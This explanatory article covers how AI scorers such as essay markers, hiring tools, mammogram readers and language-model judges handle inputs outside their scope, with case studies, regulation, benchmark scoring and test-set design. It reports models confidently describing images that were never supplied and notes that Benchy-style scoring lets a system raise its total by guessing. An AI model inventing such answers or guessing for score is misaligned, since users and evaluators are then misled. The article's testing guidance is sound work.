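# Out-of-scope inputs to AI scorers: testing whether a system fails safely

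## AI scorers and the inputs they were not built for

An AI scorer takes in one kind of material and returns a number, grade or class for one defined task, such as a mark for an essay or a risk level for a scan. Its scope is the inputs and uses for which its makers built and validated it, as its operator states them. Scorers also receive material from outside their scope, by accident or on purpose. A tester can find out in advance how a scorer handles such material by submitting some to it.

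In 2021, the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested two English-language job interview tools by giving them answers in German. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* reports that she and her colleagues posted a fake vacancy for an office administrator, and she applied. Curious Thing, which interviews candidates by phone, gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English when she answered in English. She then retook the interview, answering every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She got the same score when she repeated the test. MyInterview, a video tool, responded to the same German text with a personality profile and a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the applicants the reporters had tried. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 344* dates the episode to 1 July 2021, and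 both makers may have changed their products since.

Neither tool gave a warning. In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI* (2024), Schellmann recalls the companies telling her that an employer would see an error message if the software could not make out a strong accent or a speech disability. MyInterview transcribed her German as a jumble of English words ("So humidity is desk a beat-up"). A psychologist working with the firm explained that the algorithm had drawn the personality traits from her voice and had not scored the content of her answers. Curious Thing's co-founder, Han Xu, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before. One speaker and a handful of interviews are too few to show how often this happens, and Schellmann calls her tests neither comprehensive nor academic, but they do show that it could happen in products then on sale. An ordinary-looking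 score, given without warning to an input that should not have been scored, is a silent failure. A warning or a refusal would have been safer, to different degrees.

### What scorers do, and why a score nearly always comes out

AI scorers are used in very different settings. In schools, they mark written work. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), for example, describes groups of language models that score students' answers in critical online reasoning. In hiring, the platforms Manatal and Talenteria compare a CV with a job description and produce a "match score". For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tried out both platforms in early 2026. In medicine, Transpara reads mammograms and gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, where 10 means an elevated risk of cancer (*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*). Developers of AI systems now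 also use language models as judges, which read another model's answer, usually along with a list of criteria, and return a grade or a verdict.

In all of these, the person who acts on the result may see little more than the score, and a 7 looks the same whether or not the scorer was built for the input.

AI scorers give scores to inputs they were not built for mostly because of how they calculate. A regression model turns its input into a list of numbers and combines them by a fixed formula into one number. The formula has no step for rejecting an input that makes no sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the danger for a model that helps to land aircraft: an image may look valid and yield a confident number even though the features the calculation depends on are absent from the model's internal representation.

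Classifiers have the same trouble in another form. A classifier first computes a raw output for each class and then, in most designs, applies a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each raw output and divides by the total:

p(class *i*) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose there are two classes and the raw outputs are 4 and 1. Then e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, and dividing each by their sum of 57.3 gives 95% and 5%. The shares must add up to one, so nothing is left for "neither". They depend only on the gap between the raw outputs, so −10 and −13 also give 95% and 5%, although both might reflect very weak evidence. A meaningless input that happens to produce outputs three units apart therefore gets the same 95% score as a clear case.

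*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) observed that softmax closely resembles a function that picks one winner, so it rarely gives all classes equal probability when an input is unfamiliar. The paper also found that the top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones. Confidence is therefore somewhat informative, but not reliable enough to judge an individual input.

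In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify emergency department photographs as hives, shingles or cellulitis. On 100 images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, it got 96 right. One of the four errors was a case of shingles that it classed as hives, with a recorded probability of 1.00. That patient did have one of the three diseases. Lee and colleagues point out that the network would also assign one of the three to a patient with contact dermatitis or a drug rash, because it has no other class to choose. The test images included no such patients, so how confident the network would be about them is unknown.

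A language model used as a judge can produce free text, so it could in principle write that the document in front of it is a shopping list. Developers often remove that option because their software needs a fixed field to read. The feature described in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* makes a model's reply conform to a form that the developer specifies, apart from cases such as a safety refusal or a reply cut short. If the form has a required field for a score from 1 to 6, the model will put something there. OpenAI warns that a model given input completely unrelated to the form may make up values to fill it, and suggests instructing the model to return empty fields or a set sentence instead. A developer can also let a field hold "null" to allow a null result, an explicit "not scored", which differs from a score of zero because zero is a judgement on the work.

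Scoring every input is a design choice, and some AI scorers do withhold a score. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, reports that 296 of 7,829 mammograms received no Transpara score, for a range of technical reasons. Five of the women whose mammograms went unscored had breast cancer or later developed it, so withholding a score is safe only if someone else reads the scan. Failing to process a file is also very different from recognising that an image isn't a mammogram.

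### Out of scope is not the same as out of distribution

A large literature studies inputs unlike those a model was trained on, which researchers call out-of-distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) puts it this way: "The training set of your model defines what is out of distribution". An out-of-scope input is one that the operator's stated scope excludes, whether or not it resembles the training data. Inputs are often both, but a test for one can fail as a test for the other, as four examples show.

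| Input | Within the stated scope? | Like the training data? | Effect of a test of unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary essay on the set question | Yes | Yes | Lets it through, correctly |
| A valid scan from a new machine | Yes | No | Flags it, though the patient needs a reading |
| A holiday photo sent to a retina reader | No | No | Usually flags it |
| A fluent essay on the wrong question | No | Yes | Misses it |

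Scans from a machine unfamiliar to the scorer are a difficult case. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial scorer on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The scorer rates each examination from 0 to 100, and an executive of its maker said the company had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machine and 3 on a Philips one, and the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and family history. With one threshold for all machines, the scorer flagged 60 of the 62 cancers that screening had found on the Siemens machine but only 21 of 33 on the Philips. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised this to 25 of 33, which Blum and colleagues still consider poor. A warning about the unfamiliar machine would have been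 useful, but rejecting the scans as invalid would have been a mistake because they were proper mammograms of women who had come to be screened.

Unfamiliarity is a good guide to whether an input such as a holiday photo is out of scope. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, note that a standard model trained on nine retinal conditions will give a diagnosis even for a picture that shows no retina. They built a version that also computes an uncertainty score, and it flagged 96% of 17,125 everyday photographs, leaving about 650 that it would have diagnosed without a warning. On two sets of retinal images showing diseases outside the nine, the share flagged fell to 87% and 82%, so the out-of-scope images that most resembled in-scope ones were missed more often.

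A test of unfamiliarity would miss an essay on the wrong question, because its vocabulary, length and grammar match those of thousands of essays in the training data. It may even be a good essay. The topic might register as unfamiliar if the scorer was trained on a single question, but not if it was trained on many. Such an essay does not always cause a silent failure. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that a scorer based on a language model penalised off-topic answers heavily and often gave them the lowest possible score. Whether that is the right outcome depends on the operator's rules. Some marking schemes award zero for an off-topic answer, which puts the essay in scope. But if the school handed out the wrong question paper, the student should get a null result.

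Aviation has a clearer example of familiar inputs that fall outside the scope. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its scope was a cone of permitted positions and angles. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the existing training set, about 64%, lay inside that cone. A detector fitted to the whole set would have learned to treat the rest as normal. The researchers removed those out-of-scope images before training, and in operation they checked the scope using the aircraft's recorded position and attitude rather than the image. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives a similar example of a car component meant for use in Germany. A street across the border may look just like a German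 one, but the car's location shows that it is out of scope.

Tests of unfamiliarity also miss some unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which were not in its training data. Nothing in that training rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A common detector that measures distance between features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

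Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, use a similar term, "out-of-model-scope", for any input that a model gets wrong, however ordinary. They argue that a safety monitor should catch these inputs rather than out-of-distribution ones, partly because nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. For example, moderately brightening a set of test photographs cut one model's accuracy from 94% to 80%, but no fact decides whether the brightened photographs are out of distribution. The argument is persuasive for inputs that have a right answer. But a holiday photo has no correct diagnosis, so the operator's statement of scope has to determine whether it is out of scope.

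### Mistakes, bad faith and attacks

The people who send out-of-scope inputs have different reasons, and a tester who makes up such inputs needs to keep the reasons apart. Many are honest mistakes. Hospitals mislabel X-rays, and *Practical applications of deep learning* describes a network that sorts radiographs by body part and view, partly to correct such labels and partly to send each image to the right specialist model. A job applicant may forget to finish a template. When Privacy International submitted CVs written by ChatGPT with placeholders still in them, including one for "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]", they outscored CVs written by people on both platforms. (Talenteria has since told the group that it has updated its models and scoring logic; Manatal did not reply.)

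Someone acting in bad faith submits an answer they know is empty and hopes for a mark anyway. Schellmann also imitated this, by answering every question in a video interview with "I love teamwork". She told Welcome to the Jungle that she still received a fairly high score. Unlike this trick, an engineered attack takes technical skill, because the attacker computes a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model fail with high confidence. Such attacks are mainly a computer security topic, and are relevant to scope only when they show how a scorer treats material without content.

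### Four places to put the protection

One view is that a separate check should examine each input before scoring and stop anything outside the stated scope. Others would rather have the scorer measure its own uncertainty and abstain when it is high, as Wang and colleagues' retina reader does. A more optimistic view is that a more capable scorer would recognise an off-topic essay while reading it. The oldest answer is a human reviewer. Gizmodo, reporting on the German interviews, remarked that personnel staff might catch the garbled transcript, though they would have to open it first.

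## What counts as failing safely

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Measure 2.6 of its *AI RMF Core* (2023) comes close to describing out-of-scope inputs. Under this measure, an organisation should show before deployment that its system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Knowledge limits differ slightly from scope, since a fluent essay on the wrong question is out of scope but may be well within a scorer's knowledge limits. Under other items, the organisation should document both the limits and the intended use, so a tester who follows the framework can test the system against both.

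Measure 2.6 does not specify what a safe failure looks like, but the Playbook, NIST's companion list of suggested actions, gives some guidance. When a system is used outside its valid range, NIST suggests warning the people who rely on the output, asking for human review and logging the input. It also suggests recording the range of conditions under which tests have shown the system to fail safely, and trying to widen that range over time.

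NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's home page, but no new text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording remains current. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that NIST announced in August, still refers to the existing framework. NIST will update the Playbook only after it updates the framework, according to a notice on the Playbook's *Manage* chapter.

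The EU AI Act is law, but its wording on this point is looser. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers "may" achieve this through backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. An English test that stops when someone speaks German would fit that description. A test that gives the German speaker 1 out of 5 would not, though its maker could still argue that it was as resilient as possible.

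*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires developers to declare how accurate a system is, but not how often it scores inputs it should have refused. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, includes yes-or-no checks, such as whether a company has completed and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. If that check is taken literally, a scorer could pass it even if the recorded tests showed that it graded every shopping list it received instead of refusing them.

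These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. For high-risk systems used in employment and education, the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Six outcomes in order

Neither NIST nor the EU ranks the possible outcomes, and a ranking needs a criterion. A reasonable one is that a failure is safer the less likely anyone is to act on a score that the input cannot support, and the sooner someone who can sort the matter out hears about it. Suppose a candidate answers a spoken English test in German. From safest to least safe, the system could respond with:

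1. A refusal with a reason and a hand-off. The system reports that the answers are not in English, withholds the score and sends the recording to someone whose job is to deal with it.
2. A null result. The record reads "not scored". Nobody will mistake this for a judgement of the candidate's English, but nobody has instructions to do anything about it either.
3. A halt with an error. No false score comes out, but the operator may take the halt for a crash and submit the same file again. Other candidates in the batch may have to wait.
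4. The lowest score. The record now shows a candidate with very poor English. This may prompt a question, especially from the candidate.
5. A middling score, like the 6 out of 9 that Schellmann received. It gives nobody a reason to look.
6. A high score. The candidate goes forward on no evidence at all, and has no reason to complain.

Returning a score with a warning attached would rank somewhere between halting and returning only the lowest score. Its exact position depends on whether the warning stays with the number when another program copies that number.

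Withholding a score is safer than giving a meaningless one in nearly every setting, provided that someone follows up. If the system does give a meaningless score, a low one is safer when high scores bring a benefit, but a high one is safer when the score measures risk. On a mammogram, for example, a meaningless high score leads to tests that the woman may not need, while a meaningless low score could leave a cancer undetected.

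### Is the lowest score safe enough?

Some hold that the lowest score is safe enough because nobody gains by it. A candidate who answers every question with "I love teamwork", for example, doesn't get the decent mark they hoped for. Downstream software often expects a number, and it can accept a low one without changes. The practice is also established. E-rater, an essay scorer from the testing company ETS, reports zero as a fallback, and some language-model scorers give off-topic answers the lowest mark. An honest candidate who receives a 1 by mistake has good reason to query it, so the error may come to light, whereas a candidate with an undeserved 4 will probably not report it.

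The opposing view is that only a null result is safe, because a zero is a false statement about a person or a case. Readers will take it to mean that the scorer assessed something and found it worthless. Once recorded, nobody can distinguish it from a zero that a candidate earned. It lowers the school's average and may end up in the next scorer's training data. Zeros can also hide the operator's own mistakes. If a faulty microphone produces three hundred zeros in a morning, the results look like a weak group of candidates, whereas three hundred nulls would look like a fault.

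The claim that nobody gains is also doubtful. When people compete for a job, one applicant's mistaken zero helps all the others. A person who wants a low score, such as a fraudster whose transactions are scored for risk, gains directly.

On a scale from 1 to 5, an output of "1 out of 5" is the lowest available score and does not look like a fallback. How much this matters depends on the use.

In a language test, the score of 1 is defensible as a description of the recording, which contains no English. But employers and universities will read it as a description of the candidate, and for Schellmann, who did well when she answered in English, it would have been badly wrong. A candidate who sees the 1 may be able to ask for a retake, though this takes time and perhaps means paying a second fee. A job applicant may hear only that the employer has chosen someone else, and so the one person who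 could have spotted the mistake never learns of it.

In a school exam, a score of 1 is correct if the marking scheme prescribes it for off-topic answers, but wrong if the school handed out the wrong paper or the scanner cut off the page. A teacher may well query a 1 given to a strong pupil but is less likely to query one given to a weak pupil, so this safeguard protects weak pupils less.

Suppose an exam has five questions, each worth 5 marks. A pupil gets 4 on each of four questions and a 1 on the fifth, which the scorer could not read, for a total of 17 out of 25, or 68%. If the scorer returns a null instead and the examiners leave that answer out, the pupil has 16 out of 20, or 80%. But pupils could exploit a rule that always leaves out unscored answers. A pupil who would have earned 4 on each of four questions and a 2 on the hardest, for a total of 72%, could hand in something illegible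 for the hardest question and get 80%. So the null has to be provisional, and someone must read the answer or arrange another sitting before the total goes out.

Cancer screening is the clearest case against giving the lowest score to inputs the software can't assess. Suppose a programme sends home every woman whose mammogram scores 1, and radiologists read only the rest. If the file is corrupt or shows the wrong part of the body, a 1 is the most dangerous output the software could give. Even a 5 would be better, because a radiologist would then open the file and see the problem. A woman sent home with good news will not complain, so the error may go unnoticed until a tumour is found. In the Australian study, the unscored cases included five women with cancer. If the software had given those cases the lowest score, a programme using this rule would have sent the five women home without anyone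 reading their scans.

The lowest score is therefore tolerable where it disadvantages the sender, and the sender both sees it and can have it corrected. A language test with a proper appeals process comes close to meeting these conditions, but screening meets none of them. Advocates of a null result are right that the record should not contain an invented number, but they can overstate its benefit. If nobody follows up the unscored mammograms, those women are no better off than if the software had given each mammogram a 1.

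### When stopping does harm

Safety engineers distinguish fail-safe systems, which are safe once they stop, from fail-operational ones, which have to keep working through a fault. A train can usually stop when its signalling fails, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its flight controls need backups. The EU AI Act makes some provision for both. Article 14 requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state", which is possible only if the system has one. The backup plans in Article 15 suit systems that have no safe way to stop.

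Most scorers can safely stop without giving a score. Marking an essay two days late does no harm unless the delay makes the student miss a deadline, such as one for university admission. By contrast, the runway-finding model described earlier can safely refuse shortly before touchdown only if a pilot is ready to take over at once.

Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency lies between the two. It may refuse to rate a patient, but the hospital still has to put that patient somewhere in the queue. The hospital can separate the score from the action by recording the patient as "not scored" and treating the case as urgent until a nurse has looked at it. If an operator enters the highest urgency score instead, the patient gets the same quick attention but has a false rating on file. Stating a default action for each kind of refusal avoids the false rating.

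Refusals also create work. In the Australian study, 3.8% of mammograms went unscored. At that rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women would have about 3,800 scans for people to read without the scorer's help. A hospital where radiologists read every scan anyway may handle these easily. But a programme that bought the software because it was short of radiologists may have nobody to read them, and the delay could harm other patients too. NIST advises organisations to plan for manual or partly automated alternatives when they decide what resources an AI system needs.

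Refusing to score an applicant can also amount to rejecting them. The interview companies told Schellmann that their software returns an error message when it cannot make out someone's speech, which is less misleading than a made-up score. But an employer with a hundred ranked applicants may never open the file of the one without a score, and a list sorted from highest to lowest will often put the blanks at the bottom. An applicant with a speech disability might get the same error at every company that uses the tool. For that applicant, a refusal is safe only if it leads to a different form of assessment in time for the result to count.

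### Null in the record, zero in the total

An operator who records null results still has to decide how to count them. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Benchy is a language and software engine for running benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI systems. It matters here that the grade goes to an AI system rather than a person.

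Benchy sorts each answer into one of three classes. A valid output has all the required fields, each of the right type, and receives a score *s* that may be zero if everything in it is wrong. An invalid output breaks the required form, for example by omitting a field. An execution error means that no output arrived, perhaps because the connection timed out. For invalid outputs and execution errors, Benchy stores the score as null. When it calculates the total over *N* questions, however, each null counts as zero:

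total = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N, where q_i = s_i for a valid output and 0 otherwise

Daniel and colleagues give a sample report in which a system is given 100 questions and produces 96 valid outputs, two invalid outputs and two execution errors. Its total score is 0.86. If Benchy excluded the four failures, the system would score 86/96, or about 0.90.

Counting a null as zero hides the reason for a low total. A system that answers all 100 questions and gets 86 right scores 0.86, and so does one that gets 86 right and crashes on the other 14, although an engineer would fix them differently. Leaving the nulls out hides the failures, so a system could answer ten easy questions correctly, crash on ninety and score 100%. Storing a zero in place of the null would be worse than either, because nobody could later find out what had happened. Benchy avoids this by keeping the null in the record and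 publishing the number of failures beside the total, though this only helps if people read both numbers.

Benchy's classes do not capture silent failure, because an output's validity depends only on its form. Suppose a system must extract the total from an invoice, but someone has replaced the image with a holiday photo. If the system invents a total of 121.00, its output is valid. Returning null would be honest, but Benchy does not accept null as a field value, so that output is invalid and scores the same as a crash. A guess can never score lower than that and may occasionally be right, so a system can raise its overall score by guessing.

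This is defensible for a benchmark in which every question has an answer, but it would be a poor way to test refusals. Within Benchy's rules, a benchmark's author can avoid this by defining the grade as a fixed list of values, such as 1 to 5 and "not scored", so that a refusal can be the correct answer and earn full marks.

Benchy treats faults in the test data differently. If a record does not fit the declared format, Benchy aborts the whole run and gives no total, so that the AI system does not lose marks for an error in the data. This is sensible for a benchmark, because a bad question spoils the comparison. In a screening programme, the same rule would let one corrupt file delay everyone's results.

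When a system fails to answer, Benchy counts a zero in that system's total. In an exam, the zero would penalize the pupil, even when the scorer was at fault. A school can avoid this by giving the pupil a provisional null and, if the answer turns out to have been valid, counting the refusal against the scorer.

### Measuring a safe failure

Testers can measure how safely a system fails by submitting inputs they already know are out of scope. NIST suggests collecting figures on "out-of-range performance" and incident response times, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Four measures cover most of what matters. The table's invented example assumes that a school submits 200 out-of-scope answers to an exam scorer five days before results are due.

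| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of silent failure | Out-of-scope inputs that get an ordinary score and no warning, divided by all out-of-scope inputs | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Refusals with a correct reason | Refusals whose stated reason matches the actual problem, divided by all refusals | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Refusals that reach a person | Refused inputs that someone has opened, divided by all refusals | 171 of 180 (95%) |
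| Time until they do | Time from refusal to opening, compared with the deadline | 141 opened within five days |

Wang and colleagues' retina reader had a silent failure rate of about 4% on everyday photographs by the first of these measures. Giving an out-of-scope input the lowest score also counts as a silent failure, unless the marking rules call for that score. The tester should also submit valid inputs and report how many the system refuses, because a scorer that refuses everything has a silent failure rate of zero.

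The reason a system gives for rejecting an input matters because people act on it. A candidate who is told that her microphone is faulty may buy a new one and then answer in German again. A wrong reason also suggests that the system may have rejected the input by luck and might miss the next one like it.

The tester should count a case as handed off only once someone has opened it, since an unread message protects nobody. Cases still waiting must be included in the delay figures. If the school calculated the average delay from only the 171 answers that someone had opened, it would leave out the nine that were forgotten.

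In the example, someone looked at only 141 of the 200 answers (about 70%) before the results went out, even though each percentage looks respectable on its own. Of the other 59 answers, 20 received a false mark, nine were never opened, and 30 reached a person too late.

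## How to build out-of-scope test inputs

The first out-of-scope inputs that come to mind, such as a holiday photo or a page of German, are often the easiest to reject. A system that rejects them may still score an essay that answers the wrong question. Building a more demanding test set takes six steps.

1. Write the scope as conditions that someone can check. "Suitable for student essays" gives the tester nothing to break, whereas "150 to 600 words by the exam software's count" does.
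2. Break one condition at a time. A German shopping list of 60 words has the wrong language, the wrong form and the wrong length. If the system refuses it, the length check alone may have done the work, and a German essay of 400 words might still get a mark.
3. Vary how far the inputs stray. For each condition, make some inputs that only just break it and others that break it flagrantly.
4. Write down the right response before running anything, including the reason the system should give and who should receive the case. A tester who has already seen a poem get 1 out of 5 will find it easy to decide that 1 is about right.
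5. Add controls, meaning valid inputs that look odd. They measure false rejections, which are valid inputs that the system refuses or holds back.
6. Have two people label every input as in or out of scope, separately and without seeing what the scorer did with it.

### An essay scorer, worked through

Suppose an exam board uses a scorer that marks typed English essays of 150 to 600 words from 1 to 5. This year's question is whether towns should ban cars from their centres. The board writes its scope as seven conditions:

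- The file contains typed text that the software can read.
- The text is in English, apart from short quotations.
- It has 150 to 600 words by the exam software's count.
- At least 150 words remain after removing repeated passages and wording copied from the question paper.
- It is an essay in continuous prose from start to finish.
- A reader can state what it argues.
- It addresses the set question.

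Only a reader can judge whether an essay addresses the question, though a program can check its word count. A condition that needs a reader is still checkable if two readers of the same essay would normally agree.

The conditions yield ten types of test input. For each type, the scorer should withhold the score and give the reason listed in the last column. An examiner then reads the answer, unless the table names someone else.

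| Family | Just out of scope | Far out of scope | Reason and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | A file with only the candidate's number | An empty file | "No essay found"; the school checks the upload |
| Picture instead of text | A scan of a printed essay | A photo of a handwritten one | "No readable text" |
| Wrong language | An essay whose last third is in German | An essay entirely in German | "Not all in English" |
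| Wrong length | 149 or 601 words | 20 or 3,000 words | "Too short" or "too long" |
| Another question | A good essay on free buses | A good essay on school uniforms | "Off topic"; the examiner also checks which paper the school handed out |
| Copied question | The question paper's wording plus 100 words of the pupil's own | The question pasted until it fills 200 words | "Too little original text" |
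| Repeated paragraph | A 100-word paragraph twice, lightly reworded | A 50-word paragraph eight times | "Too little original text" |
| Generated nonsense | Grammatical sentences about cars that add up to no argument | Random words | "No argument found" |
| Poem | Blank verse set out as paragraphs | Rhyming couplets | "Not an essay" |
| Half-valid text | A 300-word essay, then 50 words of chat about lunch | A 160-word essay, then a 400-word recipe | "Contains other material"; the examiner decides what to mark |

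Some test inputs are unavoidably out of scope for more than one reason. A blank file, for example, is too short and also has no language or topic, so a refusal alone doesn't show which check rejected it. Only the stated reason shows whether the system recognised that the file was blank.

The row for essays that answer another question assumes that the board has decided against giving off-topic essays the lowest mark. The board also needs to decide how to treat half-valid text. The candidate may have pasted the recipe by accident, and the 160 words before it may be a decent essay, so refusing to score the text would be harsh, but ignoring the recipe would reward padding. If the board's staff can't agree on the right response, they have found a gap in their rules before it affects a candidate.

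Generated nonsense is the easiest kind of out-of-scope input to produce in bulk. The best-known example is the Babel essays, which came from a program built to fool essay scorers.

For each family of out-of-scope inputs, the tester should also write a control, which is a valid essay that resembles them. The control for wrong lengths can be an essay of exactly 150 words. The control for wrong languages can be an essay that quotes a German mayor and translates the quotation, and the control for repeated paragraphs can be one that ends each paragraph with the same short refrain. An essay arguing that the question is badly framed is also valid, as is one by a pupil with dyslexia who misspells every fifth word, because both still address the question. The scorer should give each control an ordinary mark, close to the one an examiner would give.

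### Making inputs from real material

It is quicker to take real answers with known marks and change one thing in each than to write hundreds of essays from scratch, which also tend to sound alike. Each original answer serves as a comparison for its altered version.

For any scorer that marks answers to questions, the tester can re-pair genuine answers with questions they were not written for. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* describes two versions for a test of students' personal skills. One moved each answer to a different question about the same skill, such as collaboration. The other moved it to a question about a different skill, and the scorer penalised this mismatch more heavily. The researchers used 545 answers, taking up to two from each of ten score bands for each of 30 questions. This matters because a random sample would be mostly middling answers, and a silent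 failure is most serious when a strong answer keeps its good mark under the wrong question. Someone also has to read the new pairs, because an answer can fit its new question by accident. For example, an essay on banning cars might be a fair answer to "How could towns reduce pollution?"

The same study used graded corruption, which damages a text by measured amounts. A program altered each character with a fixed probability, from 5% up to 50% in steps of five points. Of the alterations, 40% replaced a character with a random letter, 30% deleted a character and 30% inserted a random letter. The researchers regard random errors as a worst case because people's spelling mistakes follow patterns. Scores barely changed until the probability reached about 35%.

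Whether that is good news depends on where the scope ends. At 5% damage the text is a hasty essay that deserves a mark, and at 50% it is nearly a random string, but no single step between them takes it out of scope. One solution is to ask two readers to write down what each damaged essay argues and to draw the line where their accounts stop matching. Essays with less damage than that become controls.

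For scorers that read images, the simplest alteration is to remove the image, which imitates a common accident, a failed upload. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phantom-0, a test made of questions about pictures in 20 categories, with no pictures attached. On average, the models from 2025 that were tested confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of the kind evaluators often use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models, so a tester should submit inputs with exactly the instructions the live system uses.

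Removing the image is a fair test only if the question can't be answered without it. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. The result also depends on which response is marked correct. Without the images, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions, far below the 20% expected from guessing, largely because it often refused to answer. That would have been a good result if refusal had been marked correct.

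Swapping the image can test whether a model reads the picture or whether it declines a question that has no answer. To test the first, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct, so each question was still answerable. To test the second, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, chose replacements that made the question unanswerable. They showed every question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image from another field. Only the image changed, so any difference in the response came from the image. For a question about a chest X-ray, the four images might be the patient's own X-ray, a black square, another patient's X-ray and a photo of an invoice.

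### A full medical example

Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger test, called MedOOD, in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*. It is designed around a classifier that sorts brain tumours into glioblastomas and lower-grade gliomas. The classifier is meant for MRI scans of adults who have a glioma, taken with a setting called T1-weighting. The researchers used public collections to make 21 sets of other scans, which differ from these in five ways.

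| What changes | Sets | Contents | Average separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 10 | 75 scans each with simulated faults, such as head movement, noise or a missing half | 91% |
| Patients | 2 | 99 scans of children with glioblastoma; 60 of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa | 70% |
| Type of scan | 3 | Two other MRI settings, 75 scans each; 150 CT scans | 94% |
| Diagnosis | 4 | Multiple sclerosis, stroke, surgery for epilepsy, and healthy adults | 68% |
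| Organ | 2 | 80 scans of the abdomen; 150 of the lower spine | 100% |

The score is for a detector that Lotfi and colleagues built to run alongside the classifier. It is the probability that the detector rates a random scan from the altered set as stranger than a random valid one, so random guessing would score 50%.

Simulating faults can turn a vague condition such as "adequate quality" into test inputs. The researchers rotated the image by up to 10 degrees and shifted it by up to 10 mm to imitate head movement, and cut away half the scan to imitate a broken file transfer. They also halved or doubled the apparent size of the brain, and added errors to the step that aligns each brain with a standard map. The detector perfectly separated images with head movement and noisy images, but scored only 62% on low-resolution images.

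The scans from the two other MRI settings are the best example of breaking one condition at a time. They come from the same 75 patients whose ordinary scans are in the test, so only the scan type differs. The CT scans come from other people, so a detector that flags them might be reacting to the patients or their diseases rather than the scan type.

That problem affects the diagnosis sets even more. Each comes from a different collection, so a detector could respond to differences in hospital equipment instead of the disease. The researchers reduced this risk by removing the skull from every brain image and resampling all scans to the same resolution. As a control, they also included 80 valid scans of glioblastoma patients from a hospital in Bern that had supplied no training data. A detector that only responds to unfamiliar hospitals would wrongly flag these scans as out of scope.

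MedOOD tests for unfamiliar scans, so an operator who wants to test scope has to relabel part of it. The healthy adults are clearly out of scope, because the classifier can only choose between two kinds of tumour. Children are out of scope if the operator's statement specifies adults. The African patients are adults with gliomas, so under a scope of "adults with glioma" they belong with the controls. Their scans are often of lower quality and show more advanced disease, so, like the mammograms from the Philips machine, they may warrant a warning but not a refusal. If the operator labelled these patients out of scope, the test would count every refusal of one as a success.

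### Near and far inputs

Researchers call out-of-scope or unfamiliar inputs "near" when they closely resemble valid ones and "far" when they don't. An essay on free buses is near the set question, and an empty file is far from it. In MedOOD, the spine is far from the brain, while a brain that has had a stroke is near one with a tumour.

The detector scored perfectly on spines and abdomens, but Lotfi and colleagues report that to catch 95% of the stroke scans, it would have to refuse 128 of the 155 valid ones (83%). Testing only other organs would have missed this weakness. Their second test used small images, with slices of the abdomen seen from above as the valid inputs. The detector scored 100% on all four far sets, which included skin photographs and blood cells, but 78% on slices of the same organs seen from the front.

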